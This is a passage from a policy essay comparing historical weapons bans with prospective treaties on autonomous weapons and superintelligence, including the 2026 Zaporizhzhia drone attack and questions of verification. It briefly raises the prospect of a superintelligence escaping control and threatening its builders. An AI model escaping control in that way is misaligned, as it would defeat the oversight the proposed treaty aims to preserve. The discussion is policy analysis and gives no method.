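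Governments have restricted profitable technologies before. Several European countries blocked new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Each government could get most of what it wanted by acting within its own borders. German voters who feared an accident at a German reactor were safer once those reactors closed, even though France kept its own running. A country that gives up superintelligence makes the sacrifice at once, but is safe only if the other leading developers stop too.

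### Is great-power opposition a separate cause?

The great powers have mostly opposed bans on weapons they wanted to keep. The United States opposed a protocol on blinding lasers until the Pentagon decided it could do without them. American demands in the landmine negotiations mainly protected the mines the Pentagon still wanted. No nuclear-armed government has accepted the nuclear ban.

Military value explains only part of states' positions. Between 2004 and 2025 the United States dropped or restored the aim of joining the landmine treaty each time the presidency changed party, while the military situation in Korea changed much less. In November 2026 Russia would not let other states negotiate a protocol that it was free not to join. JURIST reported that Russia considered existing law sufficient and cited an earlier paper in which it had called for balancing humanitarian concerns against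 defence interests within the consensus framework. This position protects Russia's weapons and its veto, which it would want to keep whatever the subject.

If great powers oppose a ban mainly because they value the weapon, better diplomacy will not change their position. They would have to come to see the weapon as less useful or more dangerous to themselves. That could happen more easily with superintelligence than with landmines, because mines mostly hurt people in other countries, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it. A government that believed this would happen would have a selfish reason to stop developing superintelligence, provided that its rivals stopped too. The Pentagon reasoned similarly about the spread of blinding lasers.

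### An autonomous weapons treaty without the great powers

A treaty on autonomous weapons could do some good even if the United States, Russia and China didn't join. Members could bar their armies from using autonomous weapons that target people and their companies from exporting them. If the treaty left interceptors like the Octopus legal, members would give up less of their defence than under a general ban.

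Keeping the technology away from other countries would be harder. The computers found in the drones at Zaporizhzhia were Nvidia Jetson Orins, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers there can get them through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Export controls would probably work better on finished weapons than on small computers with many civilian uses.

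The treaty would also have the least effect where the weapons are already in use. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reported that supporters of binding rules pointed to AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Unless the forces fighting there accepted the rules, civilians would have little protection beyond whatever stigma the treaty created. Governments near Russia might stay out for the same reason five of them left the landmine treaty.

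### A device, a function and a level of capability

Horowitz and Macdonald noted that governments had agreed to ban landmines before settling on a definition. They thought autonomous weapons would need to be defined first, because the category might be enormous. It could include homing missiles, for example, unless it was limited to machines with advanced cognitive abilities, as the British government then proposed.

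This objection is somewhat weaker than it was. The Oslo Process had already shown that governments could commit to a ban long before they agreed on its scope, and in September 2026 the CCW's experts, who work by consensus, adopted a common description of a lethal autonomous weapon. But such a description is still difficult to apply to a real weapon. Investigators believe that an operator programs the Molniya drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that as the drone approaches, it picks out an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. The experts' description excludes attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and when to strike it. Russia could argue that the operator chose the target, the petrol station, while Ukraine could reply that the target was the tank, which the drone selected.

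In 2021 the two political scientists in Germany who proposed a vote inside the CCW explained that such disputes are likely because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, and the result may look just like a piloted weapon. A weapon's autonomy can also change after purchase. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armies write rules for a weapon before they buy it, but a software update a week after the purchase could greatly expand what it can do.

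Horowitz and Macdonald therefore recommended a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. That would help with the Molniya, because investigators found no antenna on the drones, so the operator could not have called one off after launch and had very little control over it, whatever the weapon is called. Horowitz and Macdonald had already seen the drawback that governments would argue about the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" as they had argued about "autonomous". Most cases will be less clear than the Molniya, which could not receive a signal.

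A ban on superintelligence would have to define a level of capability that no system has reached. MIRI's draft instead limits the amount of computing used in training, which can be measured, much as the cluster munitions convention relies on the number and weight of submunitions. But while a submunition's weight doesn't change, governments would have to keep lowering the computing limit as training methods improved, and they could disagree about each change.

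### The first reported victims

A Russian drone guided by AI killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). If the Ukrainian account of the attack is right, Horowitz and Macdonald's point that autonomous weapons had no victims is out of date.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly good. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others that hit the city found cameras and small computers, but no antennas. They could read the code, which they said showed what the drones had been trained to attack.

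But all of this evidence comes from officials and experts on one side of the war. Reporters photographed parts of two similar drones, but the published report did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The study that discredited the M-85 submunition was more convincing because it also used test results from an army that owned the weapon. An examination by the UN or another neutral body would make the Zaporizhzhia case much more useful in negotiations.

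A weaker, earlier claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that around mid-2024, ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without any human oversight. Ukraine has not confirmed this. According to Small Wars Journal, the claim still matters because armies may start preparing for such weapons before anyone has proved that they exist.

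More deaths from autonomous weapons may not produce the kind of record that helped the landmine campaign. A surgeon can recognise a mine injury, but scholars in Germany have pointed out that autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound. Shrapnel from an autonomous drone injures people in the same way as shrapnel from a piloted one, so hospitals cannot count the victims separately unless somebody recovers the weapon and finds out how it worked.

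The Zaporizhzhia case also complicates the campaign's arguments. Campaigners have long warned that machines will not be able to tell civilians from soldiers. The two scholars thought this argument was risky because the technology might improve. They recommended stressing that a machine violates human dignity when it makes a life-and-death decision, however accurate it is. But the drone seems to have been looking for an object, not a person. CNN Brasil reports that it hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, and that shrapnel flew across the area. A more accurate strike would still have endangered the civilians who filled the petrol station, and a person had presumably chosen to send the drone there. The campaign's main demand, a ban on weapons that target people, might not have covered this drone. Its other demand, for meaningful human control, fits the case much better.

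The scholars also worried that the phrase "killer robots" made the weapons sound like science fiction and the problem seem less urgent. That is less of a concern now, and advocates have moved towards the moral argument. António Guterres, for example, has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". Better framing may have helped win votes in New York, but it did not change the American or Russian position in Geneva.

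Campaigners against superintelligence can only forecast its harms. The case against blinding lasers was also mostly a forecast, but experts could predict with confidence how the lasers would injure people. Scientists have no comparable agreement on how, or whether, a superintelligent system would escape control.

### What an inspector could check

The landmine treaty needed little inspection because mines had limited military value. A member that secretly kept some would endanger civilians and break its word but could not overturn the military balance, so the other members could accept annual reports and an occasional fact-finding mission. Hidden autonomous weapons could matter more in a war, and a hidden superintelligence project could defeat the purpose of a ban, so treaties on these would need more inspection.

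It's easier to inspect an autonomous weapon after an attack than before one. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted and its object-recognition code was still readable. This partly answers the worry in Small Wars Journal that weapons without a data link will leave no operator logs or video, and that governments will easily deny violations. But investigators were lucky that several drones failed to explode, and Russia can encrypt the next version.

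Before an attack, an inspector could check a drone for an antenna or a cable, since a drone with neither cannot have a pilot. But a drone with an antenna may still be able to attack without instructions. To rule that out, the inspector would have to read the software, which armies would be reluctant to show, and then make sure nobody changed it afterwards.

Frontier AI looks better than autonomous weapons on this one condition, verification, because the thousands of chips used to train a frontier model are hard to hide, while a Molniya drone's computer fits inside the drone. Nvidia makes both kinds of chip, but an inspector could realistically track only the training chips. However, counting them cannot show what a finished model can do.

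### Has the campaign lacked unity?

Kamnerdrat (2026) gives a different explanation for the slow progress on autonomous weapons, arguing that the campaign has a "cohesion deficit". Kamnerdrat is a master's student at Peking University, and Thailand's foreign ministry published the paper, *From Landmines to Algorithms*. Academics and robotics experts in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member group of the campaign, liked open debate, while large organisations such as Human Rights Watch were more disciplined and hierarchical. Campaign leaders wanted to focus on civilians and the law of war, and pressed the experts to drop arguments about arms races and global security. According to Kamnerdrat, this alienated some of the experts and left the campaign speaking "with a fractured voice".

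The tension may well have been real, but Kamnerdrat relies on a 2020 study for this account, and support for a treaty has grown a great deal since then. The landmine campaign was not tightly organised either, since its members chose their own work. Kamnerdrat also describes the newer campaign as seeking a total ban, although it now asks governments to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The paper appeared five months before the Zaporizhzhia attack, so its statement that the harm was still entirely anticipated needs revising.

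Kamnerdrat is more convincing when comparing the two campaigns' influence on governments. Public pressure helped move France and Britain away from the American position on landmines. The campaign against autonomous weapons has not persuaded any permanent member of the UN Security Council to leave the consensus forum. Disunity might be part of the reason, but France and Britain also have more to lose this time, and they have no rival process to join.

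Leaving out arms races may have done more harm than any quarrel the omission caused. The humanitarian argument works best with governments that worry about civilians, but the states holding back a treaty worry about their enemies' weapons. Those states might have listened more to experts who could explain how autonomous weapons would make them less safe.

On frontier AI, campaigners do not even share a demand, so Kamnerdrat's criticism may apply better to them.

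### How much can so few cases show?

Comparing landmines with cluster munitions cannot show which of these conditions are necessary for a ban, because the two cases are too similar. Both weapons were recognisable objects that many governments could do without, and both had victims who were easy to find.

The other two bans narrow the possibilities a little. Governments banned blinding lasers when the weapons had almost no victims, so a ban does not require visible victims. Nuclear weapons are easy to recognise and their survivors testified, but the nuclear ban has had little visible effect on the countries that own them. Across the four cases, governments complied most readily with bans on the weapons they valued least. This fits Horowitz and Macdonald's view that military value may matter most. But with four cases and at least five conditions, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The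 comparison also leaves out campaigns that failed before any negotiations began.

Campaigning can also affect how governments judge a weapon's military value. In the 1990s, the ICRC's study and the retired commanders' letter gave governments reasons to doubt the military value of mines. In 2025, five governments decided they might need mines after all, mainly because Russia had become more threatening.

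The cases also involved some of the same people, so the Oslo Process is weaker evidence for the method than a success by an unconnected group would have been. The difficulties some of these people have had with autonomous weapons since 2013 could mean that the method does not suit the issue, or that they followed it too closely. The political climate could also be the cause, since both treaties predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the present rivalry between the United States and China.
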